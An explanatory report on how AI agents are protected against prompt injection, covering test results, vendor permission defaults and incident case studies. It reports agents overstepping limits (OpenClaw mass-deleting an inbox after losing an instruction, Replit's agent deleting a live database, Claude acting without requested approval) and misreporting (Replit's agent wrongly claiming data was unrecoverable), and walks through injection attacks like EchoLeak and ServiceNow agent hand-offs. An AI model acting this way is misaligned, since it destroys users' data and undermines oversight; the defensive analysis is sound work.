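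The results below are for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. CaMeL-CUA is an earlier design in which the planning model writes its whole plan in advance.

| | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks mixed into the task: success rate | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| User's task completed in the same test | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Attacks that swap in a false value: success rate | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
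| User's task completed in the same test | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Harmless desktop tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Harmless web tasks completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs, which made the zeros harder to achieve. Seip and colleagues also tested the covering on 160 hand-labeled screens. It hid all of the roughly 6,500 untrusted elements that could have carried free text. But with Qwen choosing what to uncover, it also hid 77% of the trusted elements, which helps explain why the protected agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks as the unprotected one. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the protected agent also used more than four times as many tokens as the unprotected one, even with caching to reduce the cost.

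The guarantee covers only attempts to manipulate what the agent does. The agent could still reveal confidential information, for instance in a public post. The guarantee also depends on which sources the researchers chose to trust. These include GitHub, even though strangers can write there.

The approach cannot work for some tasks. If a user asks an agent to find and buy a used laptop in good condition, the only description of its condition may come from the seller. The software then has no independent source to check that description against, so the agent must either give up or ask the user, who also has only the seller's description.

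## Which protections are on by default and which organisations must set up

The protections in these tests help only when they are switched on. Vendors turn some on for everyone and leave others for users or administrators to turn on, and they changed several of these defaults during 2026.

### Two audits of what products offer

Wang and colleagues reviewed official documentation, engineering blogs and other public material on 21 products in April 2026. They found that 16 limited an agent's scope (for example, to a list of folders), 15 used approval prompts and 14 had written policies.

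These counts show what a product offers, which may differ a lot from what it does by default. A product counted if it had at least one mechanism of the relevant kind. Several of the 21 products are toolkits for building agents, such as LangChain and CrewAI, where a protection often exists only if a developer adds it. The figure of 14 for written policies seems too high. The table behind it has 14 rows, but three are for Claude Code and two are for Cursor, so it covers only 11 products.

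How well a policy works depends partly on who writes it. Users tend to write theirs in ordinary language, in a file such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, and rely on the model to follow it, so an injection that misleads the model can also defeat the policy. Separate software enforces rules much more reliably, but a developer or an administrator usually has to write them. Ordinary users therefore get the weakest kind of policy unless someone with more technical knowledge helps them.

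Permissions also tend to grow. In most of the products, a user can widen an agent's access with a click but cannot narrow it as easily, and few products show how much access has built up. Sensible limits set by an organization at the start of a project may do little to restrict the agent a few months later.

Wang and colleagues overlooked auto mode when they found in their audit that no product checked actions against the user's intent. Anthropic released auto mode on March 24 as a research preview for Team plan customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Wang and colleagues may have left it out because it was only a preview.

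From late May to early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, Codex, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They opened new accounts, connected a test Gmail account or a local folder where the product allowed it, and gave the products simple tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each permission setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

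The products tended either to ask the user very often or to rely on a model whose decisions the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. Agent mode had no permission settings for its browser and opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed permission to open it.

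Agent mode sometimes asks for confirmation because OpenAI trained it to do so before consequential actions. Users have no setting that makes it ask more often.

The Claude chatbot did not always ask for approval when its "Needs approval" setting was on. It created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Creating a draft does little harm, and the user had asked for one, but someone who picks "Needs approval" expects to be asked. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

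In Claude Cowork, a new session did not inherit folder access from an earlier one, but the earlier session still had its access whenever the user reopened it. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw this access permanently within the app. Codex was clearer because its automatic reviewer had its own switch, which was off by default, although it applied to every tool in a session at once.

Michael and Roesner studied five products from two companies, too few to represent the whole market, and could not see how the software worked inside. But their method can reveal when a setting doesn't match its description, which an audit of documentation would not.

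### The defaults in late 2026

The table lists the main protections in Anthropic and OpenAI products, mostly as of late November 2026. Administrators can also change many of the settings in the third column.

| Product | On by default | Chosen by the user | Set by an administrator for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Automatic reviewer, screening of what the assistant reads | Manual approval, sandbox, bypass mode | Rules that users can't override, list of trusted systems, ban on auto mode |
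| Claude Cowork on Enterprise plans | Manual approval for most new tasks, fresh approval in each task for connectors that can change data | Automatic reviewer | Sessions in the cloud, standing approval for connectors, access by role |
| Claude in Chrome | Ban on purchases, new accounts and permanent deletion | Manual approval, automatic reviewer or no approvals | Lists of permitted and blocked sites |
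| ChatGPT | Trained resistance, monitoring, confirmation of many important actions | Logged-out browsing in Atlas, Lockdown Mode on eligible accounts | Lockdown Mode for chosen staff, and the apps they can still use |
| Codex | Sandbox without network access, approval to go beyond it | Automatic reviewer, full access | Permitted sandbox modes, network policy |

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox with network access turned off and asks a person for approval before acting outside it. Claude Code has a model review its actions by default, and its sandbox is optional. If an injection tells Codex to upload a folder to a stranger, the upload fails unless someone approves it, but people approve most requests. In Claude Code, the same injection has to get past the reviewing model, which blocks most dangerous commands but misses some.

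An organisation can use a sandbox and automatic review together. Anthropic says that its sandbox and auto mode work independently and can be combined. OpenAI says that automatic review in Codex changes only the reviewer and does not give the agent access to more files or the network. The combination is stronger than either default, but someone has to enable it.

ChatGPT's strictest protection is Lockdown Mode, which limits how the assistant connects to the web and other outside services. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls. An attacker therefore can't make the assistant leak a password by putting it in a web address. Planted text in a stored page could still distort an answer, so the mode mainly protects against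 data theft.

OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to organizations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, an administrator creates a role with the restrictions and chooses which apps people in that role can still use. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* now also lists eligible personal accounts and small-business accounts. The mode remains optional because it disables or limits useful features. People who already worry about data theft are the most likely to turn it on, so many others who should use it are left unprotected by it.

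In logged-out mode, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser works without the user's accounts, so a malicious page can't direct it to the user's email. OpenAI recommends the mode for tasks such as researching a vacation, where the user loses almost nothing by staying logged out. It doesn't help someone who wants the agent to deal with their inbox.

Claude in Chrome prohibits some actions in every mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases, account creation, permanent deletion and "completing instructions from emails or web content". The last ban would prevent prompt injection altogether if it always held. But while software can block a purchase page fairly reliably, recognizing a planted instruction depends largely on the model.

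The guide is also inconsistent about the mode that skips all approvals. According to one passage, Claude doesn't ask for approval in this mode and nothing checks its actions. According to another, Claude needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information in every mode. An administrator would be wise to test whether this requirement holds in the mode that skips approvals before relying on it.

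Other vendors' defaults varied just as much in April, when Wang and colleagues recorded them. Google's Gemini CLI started in a restricted mode. GitHub's Copilot CLI prompted users to choose which directories to trust, but also offered a mode that skipped every approval. Cursor edited files automatically but required approval before running shell commands. Among open-source agents, OpenClaw denied actions by default at one layer while allowing tools inside its sandbox, and Aider had no sandbox. Two people using coding agents may therefore have very different protection without having chosen it.

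### How Anthropic changed its default

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, Claude Code asked for approval before every file edit and shell command, which the company called a "safe default". In the desktop app, auto mode stayed off until an administrator turned it on. Less than five months later, Anthropic announced that auto mode would be on by default.

From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans started in auto mode by default. Anthropic kept manual approval as the default for Enterprise customers and for those who use Claude through its API or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, to give their administrators time to review the change. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps for individual and Team customers, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their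 default.

By late November, current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and every cloud service. Claude Code still started in manual mode for organizations that had applied Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and in automated runs that set no mode. Nobody is there to answer a prompt in these automated runs, so Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

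Claude Cowork was switching to automatic review more slowly. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, most new tasks on Enterprise plans still started with manual approval, while tasks in the Chrome side panel started with automatic review. An Enterprise employee could therefore have a model checking actions in Claude Code and the browser, but have to approve them manually in Cowork. Sessions that run on Anthropic's servers were on by default for Team customers and off for Enterprise customers.

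Anthropic's caution with Enterprise customers makes sense, because a large company may have built its procedures around the old default. Yet Anthropic moved Team customers, which are also organizations, to the new default at the same time as individuals. A Team administrator who had already set a default kept it, but one who had never opened the settings got the new default, possibly without noticing.

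The default mode only determines how a session starts. Users can then switch, so an administrator who wants to keep them out of auto mode has to disable it. In Cowork, one setting allows automatic approval and another lets new tasks start with it, and both are on unless an owner turns them off. If Anthropic extends the new default to all Enterprise tasks, an owner who ignores the email will presumably get the new default.

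Auto mode is a better fit for teams that approve everything than for teams that read every prompt. Anthropic can't tell these teams apart when it sets one default for everyone, but an administrator may be able to.

### Telling the reviewer what the organization owns

A vendor doesn't know which servers belong to a customer, so by default Claude Code's reviewer treats saving a report to the company's own cloud storage as sending data to an outsider, and blocks it. To prevent this, administrators can list the company's domains, storage and code repositories in ordinary sentences and send the list to everyone.

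An organisation that doesn't list its trusted systems will see too many actions blocked. This is the safer mistake, although frustrated staff may switch to a mode with no checks. Failing to list sensitive systems is riskier because the reviewer has to guess which ones they are. Anthropic's default rule treats any server with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. That rule would miss a company's main customer database if it were named after a planet, though another rule might still stop a dangerous action.

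Some rules work only if the reviewer has local information. Many companies keep an internal store of approved software packages so that developers don't download malicious ones from public sites. The reviewer blocks attempts to bypass this store, but only if the company has listed the store or the user has mentioned it.

Customizing the reviewer can also weaken it. Claude Code has a list of actions that the reviewer must block whatever the user says, and the list's built-in entry covers data theft. Administrators can add entries, but if their list leaves out a special marker that means "keep the defaults", it replaces the built-in list and removes the rule against data theft. An administrator could easily make this mistake while trying to tighten security. Anthropic provides a command that prints the rules in force, and running it would reveal the error.

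If an organization adds an action to the list of softer blocks, a developer can override the block with a personal exception. Only a deny rule in the organization's managed settings, which blocks the action before the reviewer sees it, can't be overridden. Even rules that software enforces can miss commands. For example, a rule that asks for approval before "git push", the command that publishes code changes, doesn't match the same command with an extra option in the middle. To catch every version, an organization has to write a small program that inspects the full command.

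Telling the assistant what not to do gives even weaker protection. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer will block pushes, but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and lose the instruction.

Claude Code ignores reviewer settings stored inside a project, because an attacker could otherwise publish a project that came with its own exceptions. A project's files also can't put a session into auto mode or bypass mode. Both restrictions protect every user without any setup by an administrator.

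### Accounts, connectors and networks

Connectors link an assistant to other services, giving it access to email, calendars and customer records. An organization's administrators decide which connectors to allow and what each can do. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Enterprise customers have been able since May 2026 to choose which connectors, and which individual tools within them, each role can use.

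The Microsoft 365 connector has cautious defaults. At first, Claude could only use it to search and read. In July, Anthropic added tools for sending email and changing files, but nobody in an organization can use them until an administrator accepts the new permissions in Microsoft's system and the tools are turned on in a separate setting. In the holiday example, an assistant with only the original tools could have read the planted email but couldn't have sent the resignation letter.

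By default, Claude Cowork doesn't let employees permanently approve a connector tool that changes data, so they have to approve it again in each task. Cowork exempts tools that only read data, but it relies on the connector to label them, and most connectors that companies build for themselves have no labels. An employee who uses an unlabelled connector will get prompts even for harmless searches. An organisation can reduce approval fatigue without losing protection by adding accurate labels.

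Network limits can also leave gaps that an administrator might not expect. Cowork follows the organisation's list of permitted destinations when it runs code, but the list doesn't apply to web search, fetching web pages, Claude in Chrome or other connectors. Web search and the Chrome extension have their own switches, and Cowork can fetch only search results and addresses the user has shared.

Codex administrators can write a requirements file that lists the permitted sandbox modes. OpenAI's file for its own staff leaves out full access, which is a much stronger measure than advising people not to use that mode.

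In Claude Code's auto mode, the assistant asks before it first reads a file outside the project. If the user chooses to keep allowing such reads, it never asks again. That one answer can give the assistant access to most of the computer's files, including in later sessions that involve a malicious web page. A setting can block these reads in every mode, which would suit a company whose developers keep confidential documents on their laptops.

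### Logging and misuse by staff

Without logs, an organisation may never learn that an attack succeeded, though logs don't stop attacks. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can send records of Cowork's tool calls, file access and approval decisions to their security software. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) announced 28 connections to products that monitor such data, and the number has since passed 100. The organisation must connect one of these products and have someone review the results.

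Records of approval decisions would also let a company measure how often its staff refuse. The refusal rate alone is not very informative, but a company could combine it with a test like Anthropic's to find out whether its staff catch dangerous commands.

Where a Cowork session runs affects what the organisation can see. When Cowork runs on an employee's computer, it stores the conversation there. Administrators can't centrally manage or delete that conversation, although Enterprise administrators can retrieve it. Companies can run their usual monitoring software inside the virtual machine Cowork uses on that computer, but not in sessions on Anthropic's servers.

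Preventing misuse by staff requires controls that they can't turn off, since someone misusing the assistant would approve every confirmation request. Anthropic introduced one such control in August (*Inference hooks*, 2026). Before a prompt or the result of a tool call reaches Claude, Anthropic sends the conversation to a server run by the customer or its security supplier. The server returns "allow" or "deny", and denied content never reaches Claude. Anthropic offers this only to Enterprise customers, and only an owner can configure it.

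Such a server could stop an employee from pasting customer records into a chat. It could also screen tool results for injections, using company information that a vendor's detector lacks. For example, a company can check an email about a restructuring against its own records, which Anthropic can't do.

Controls on the assistant don't limit what employees can do without it. An employee whose account can copy the whole customer database can do so with or without Claude. The organisation has to restrict the account itself, which also limits the damage if an injection hijacks the assistant.

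### Two companies that did the work

Anthropic presents several customers as examples of how to set up auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February. Claude Code connects to systems such as Salesforce and Snowflake, which hold customer and business data. Garner later made auto mode the default through managed settings.

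Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner, attributes the company's confidence to its preparation. Garner built standard workflows for its engineers and collects data on how people use the assistant. Magnussen says that letting everyone build their own workflows without that data "would be very dangerous". He also told the reviewer not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. That rule would have stopped the resignation letter, but Vorwerck describes it as Magnussen's own adjustment, so other employees may not have it.

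Gusto, the payroll company, routes traffic between Claude and its connectors through a proxy server that inspects prompts and restricts tools. Gusto's agents also have narrow permissions that apply before auto mode makes any decision. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer, switches off auto mode when working on production systems and checks each tool call by hand. Kunsman describes weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

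These accounts come from Anthropic's marketing, and Anthropic chose the customers. Neither company reports how many attacks it faced, how many got through or what happened before it added these controls. The accounts show what a well-prepared organisation can do, but not that it works. Both companies also put other limits around auto mode, so it is hard to credit auto mode alone for any success.

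Both also have engineers who work on developer tools or cloud systems. A small accounting firm on a Team plan has the same auto mode in Claude Code but probably nobody to build a proxy or write a list of sensitive databases.

There is little evidence about how many organisations do this work. Few of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did, but they answered for themselves, so some of their companies may keep logs without their knowledge. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees relied on another team's setup. If many developers do the same, a company may have good controls that its staff don't understand, or it may have none while everyone assumes someone else has set them up.

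Anthropic evidently expects many people to skip the setup. When the reviewer has blocked several actions and the user has never described their environment, Claude Code offers to draft a description from the project's files and recent commands. This should help, but Claude Code saves the description in that user's settings, so an administrator still has to create a version for the whole company. The draft is also based mainly on what the assistant has already used, so it may well miss a sensitive database that nobody has connected yet.

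### Who should be responsible

One argument for making vendors responsible is that they can protect every customer with one change, including those with no security staff, as Microsoft did when it blocked macros in downloaded files. Vendors also see attacks on many customers and can update a detector before most customers have heard of the attack. Some administrators will miss or misconfigure any setting left to them, and even a diligent administrator can make things worse, as the disappearing rule against data theft shows.

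Vendors also have reasons to choose convenient defaults. Confirmation prompts and blocked actions annoy customers, and Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by saying that its users produce about 25% more pull requests. Customers therefore have good reason to want independent evidence of safety, although these incentives don't make the default unsafe.

Michael and Roesner argue for local control. They imagine a vendor that allows an assistant to send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel company and too loose for someone who never wants to share those details. They also point out that a customer service agent deals with many people who want different things, so the organisation has to set the agent's permissions instead of basing them on what the person in the conversation wants.

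In a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C sets out a rule that a model's privileges should depend on who supplied the text it is processing. Applying this rule also depends on decisions by each organisation. A vendor can build the software, but only the organisation knows what a supplier, a customer or a stranger should be able to do in its systems.

Vendors are in the best position to set protections that need no local knowledge, such as closing the network, screening web pages and blocking obviously destructive commands. Organisations have to supply the facts about their own systems and staff. It is harder to decide what should happen when an organisation supplies nothing. Claude Code trusts no outside system until someone lists it, which is sound because neglecting the list leads to extra blocks. Guessing from their names which systems are sensitive is less sound,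 because the most valuable data can end up with the least protection if nobody corrects the guesses. A vendor could reduce this risk by asking an administrator to name the sensitive systems before auto mode becomes the default for an organisation.

The European Union's AI Act also divides responsibility for human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would usually include an assistant that ranks job applicants but generally not one that helps with code or email.

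The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An approval prompt alone may not meet that standard. If a hidden note in a résumé misleads the assistant, a recruiter who sees only the final ranking and an "approve" button has no practical way to notice. The provider would need to show where the ranking came from, and the employer would need to give the recruiter enough time to check it.

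## Incidents in which a prompt or a default decided the outcome

Some incident reports give enough detail to work out which setting would have prevented the damage. Some of the best-documented incidents are errors by an agent, with no attacker involved. In others, someone planted instructions, and it matters whether that was a real attacker or a researcher demonstrating a weakness.

### Instructions that nothing enforced

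Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost hundreds of emails in February 2026 to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context, and the software lost her instruction when it compressed the earlier conversation to make room.

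The agent then started deleting mail with shell commands. In the screenshots Willison describes, Yue asks what is going on at 6:00 pm and types "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the commands keep running. She had to run to the computer and kill the processes. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* reproduces a reply from another user, who said that the single word "stop" would have halted the agent. Yue had typed only longer versions, and an emergency stop that depends on exact wording is a poor safeguard for someone in a panic.

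*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses the incident to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. OpenClaw does offer enforced limits. Its *Exec approvals* lists settings for commands on the user's machine, from blocking every command to running every command without asking. One setting shows a prompt before each command, and by default the command doesn't run if the prompt can't reach anyone. OpenClaw keeps these settings in a file outside the conversation, so compressing the conversation can't remove them.

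It isn't clear which setting Yue was using, and her version may have lacked some of the current options. But an approval prompt would have had a good chance of working. One command included the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", and even a hurried user would probably have refused it. A list of permitted commands would have needed more care, because an entry for the mail program allows deleting as well as searching unless the user also restricts the program's arguments. Giving the agent permission to read mail but not delete it would have prevented the loss without depending on anyone's attention.

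When Yue complained, the agent replied that it had saved a hard rule to its memory requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting, but that rule is still only an instruction.

A similar failure had already occurred in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

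The main cause was that Replit, by default, used one database for both development and live data and let the agent change it. SaaStr admits it had not realized this. The agent also wrongly said that nobody could restore the data, which Lemkin then recovered manually. Anyone who relies on an agent's account of its own mistake could permanently lose data that was recoverable.

Within days, Replit announced separate databases for development and production, easier recovery and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's *Development and production* now states that the agent cannot modify the live database. Changes to the database's structure made in development still reach the live version when the user publishes the app, but Replit first flags any that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. Users see this prompt less often than they would see one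 for every command, and it shows what they could lose.

SaaStr points out that a planning mode still doesn't enforce a freeze. But when development data and customer records are in separate databases, an agent that breaks a freeze damages only the development work.

Excessive access was also the issue in a disputed incident at Amazon. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, blamed a December 2025 service interruption on Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said it affected one service in one region. In The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, an Amazon spokesperson says that Kiro requests authorization before any action by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

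This explanation leaves open whether the engineer approved the change or had turned off the approval requests. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can do damage only with permissions that someone has given it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. A second person who isn't in the middle of the task therefore has to agree.

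*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who uses that phrase for companies that blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. Amazon blamed the user instead. Crawford wants a full audit of an agent's actions to establish what failed and who is responsible. Such an audit would settle the open questions about Kiro and Yue's settings.

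### Demonstrations by researchers

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email read like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. Its answer included a link to outside content, with confidential data hidden in the address. The employee's software loaded that content automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

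Copilot had three safeguards switched on, and the attack got past all of them. A detector for planted instructions missed the email because the email used ordinary wording. A filter that removes outside links from answers didn't recognize the type of link used in the attack. The software also restricted which sites it would load content from, but the permitted sites included a Microsoft service that passed the request on.

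The employee would have noticed at most a broken image. Copilot only read mail and displayed an answer, so no approval prompt appeared, and even an attentive user could not have refused.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair in that it worked on a widely used product, but it doesn't show that anyone's data was stolen.

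Krebs on Security (2026) describes a rule of thumb from Willison that explains why Copilot was vulnerable. An assistant is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Microsoft had tried to block the last of these but left a gap.

An organization could also have removed the second ingredient by blocking Copilot from reading outside email. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options for this, so administrators may not have had them when the researchers found the flaw. With this restriction, Copilot would also miss relevant messages from customers and suppliers.

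ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can hand work to one another. In another demonstration, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni created an account that could file tickets but not read other people's. He planted an instruction in a ticket and then, as an administrator, asked a fairly harmless agent to process it. That agent handed work to a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into a ticket belonging to the limited account. ServiceNow said that its product had worked as intended.

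ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used the same approach to give a malicious user administrator rights and to send company records out by email.

Several defaults made this possible. ServiceNow makes newly published agents available to other agents, and it groups agents in the same channel into one team, often without users realizing it. The agents also act with the privileges of whoever started the request. Under David C's rule, the agent would have had only the privileges of the ticket's author and couldn't have read the restricted ticket.

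Costello told The Hacker News that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behavior under certain default options (*ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked*, 2025). ServiceNow agreed that the behavior was intended. It said it would not change the system, but it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. The documentation helps only the administrators who read it, and Costello considers these settings easy to overlook.

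The attack works only when an agent's tools run without supervision. Costello therefore recommends requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send email, and says this drastically reduces the risk. An approval prompt would have given the administrator a chance to refuse. But editing a ticket is a normal part of handling it, so the prompt would have helped only if it showed that the new text came from a restricted ticket. Costello's other recommendation, to put powerful agents in separate teams, is stronger because it doesn't depend on the administrator noticing anything. AppOmni sells software that monitors these agents, so it has an interest in the problem, but ServiceNow's confirmation makes the basic account credible.

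### Attacks in the wild

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies use this request to also tell the assistant to remember them as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favor the company in later conversations about something else.

Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Adding such a button to a website takes little work because free tools can do it.

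These numbers are for attempts, and Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce some behavior reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions after a biased recommendation is hypothetical. The technique may be more common than the count suggests, because Microsoft looked only at links in email.

The company's instruction arrives as the user's own message, so safeguards that trust the user's words over outside content don't help. The attack needs one click and no approval. A careful user could inspect the link or the text in the input box, but few people will do that when they just want a summary.

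Turning off the assistant's memory would prevent the lasting effect, but users would lose a feature that many people like. Users can also review the saved memories and delete any they don't recognize, but they would have to suspect something before they thought to check. An approval prompt might work unusually well against this attack, because a question such as "Should I treat this company as a trusted source from now on?" is easy to understand and would appear rarely if the assistant asked only about lasting preferences like this one.

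Unlike the summary buttons, an attack on the coding assistant Cline in January 2026 had documented victims. According to Krebs on Security, Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and any GitHub user could start the agent by filing a report. An attacker filed one with an instruction in the title to install a software package, then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

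Krebs on Security mentions no approval step, and an automatically triggered workflow is useful mainly because nobody has to attend to it. Cline could have limited who could start the agent or prevented it from installing anything. Cline's users had even less control, since they received the malicious package as an ordinary update. Prompt injection was the attacker's first step, so fixing another weakness might also have prevented the damage.

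### Misuse by an account holder

In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division described a Russian-speaking attacker who had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate security appliances in at least 55 countries within five weeks. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker seemed to have little technical skill. The attacker used one AI service to help develop tools and plan the attacks, and another for help inside networks that were already compromised. The attacker once gave the second service a victim's full network layout, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to go further.

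As in other cases of misuse, an approval prompt would not have helped. Much of the assistance was also plans and code, which an assistant can provide without taking an action that needs approval. On the assistant's side, only the AI companies could have intervened, by training models to refuse such requests or by detecting and closing the accounts. The attacker used several services, which made this harder because each company saw only part of the activity.

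The victims' own settings mattered more. The attacker looked for devices with management ports exposed to the internet and weak passwords without a second login step, and moved on when a target had better defenses. Closing those ports and requiring a second step would probably have protected many victims, whatever the AI services did.

### Three actions that a reviewer blocked

Anthropic has published three cases from its own offices in which Claude Code's automatic reviewer stopped the assistant. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the assistant tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the assistant chose a role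 with full administrative control.

In all three cases, the assistant overreached without an attacker's involvement. After each block, it either found a safer method or asked the user. The second case resembles Yue's because both involved large-scale destructive commands during long-running work. A reviewer with a rule against mass deletion might have stopped OpenClaw even after Yue's instruction had disappeared.

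Anthropic chose these examples and did not present them alongside cases that its reviewer missed. The examples show that the reviewer has stopped serious mistakes in real work, but not how often it does so or whether a person would have approved the same actions.

Reports of people stopping an attack by refusing a confirmation prompt are even harder to find. Someone who reads a prompt and clicks "no" has little reason to tell anyone, and companies rarely publish near misses. News coverage also favors surprising stories, such as an AI safety director losing control of an agent. Case reports therefore can't be used to estimate refusal rates, attack success rates or how often safeguards work.

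None of the reports of harmful cases clearly describes a person who saw an approval prompt for the harmful action and accepted it. This could mean that missing prompts cause more damage than careless approvals. It could also mean that careless approvals are underreported, because people who approve an attack may never find out, and those who do may prefer not to publicize it.

| Case | Cause | Safeguard in place | Did a person see a prompt? | What would have helped |
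|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Agent error | An instruction, lost when the software compressed the conversation | None reported | Approval for every command, or no permission to delete |
| Replit | Agent error | A code freeze that nothing enforced | None reported | A separate live database |
| Kiro | Disputed: the agent or the engineer's permissions | Authorization requests, on by default | Unclear | A role with narrower permissions |
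| EchoLeak | Injection, demonstrated by researchers | Detector, link filter and site restrictions, all on | No | Keeping outside email away from Copilot |
| Now Assist | Injection, demonstrated by a researcher | Injection protection, on | No | Separate teams, approval for powerful tools |
| Summary buttons | Injection, attempted in the wild | Filters and memory controls, varying by assistant | No | Memory off, or approval before saving |
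| Cline | Injection, in the wild | No adequate check on incoming reports | None reported | Limits on who could start the agent and what it could install |
| FortiGate break-ins | Misuse | The AI companies' own controls, with unknown effect | A prompt would not have helped | Closed ports and a second login step on the victims' devices |
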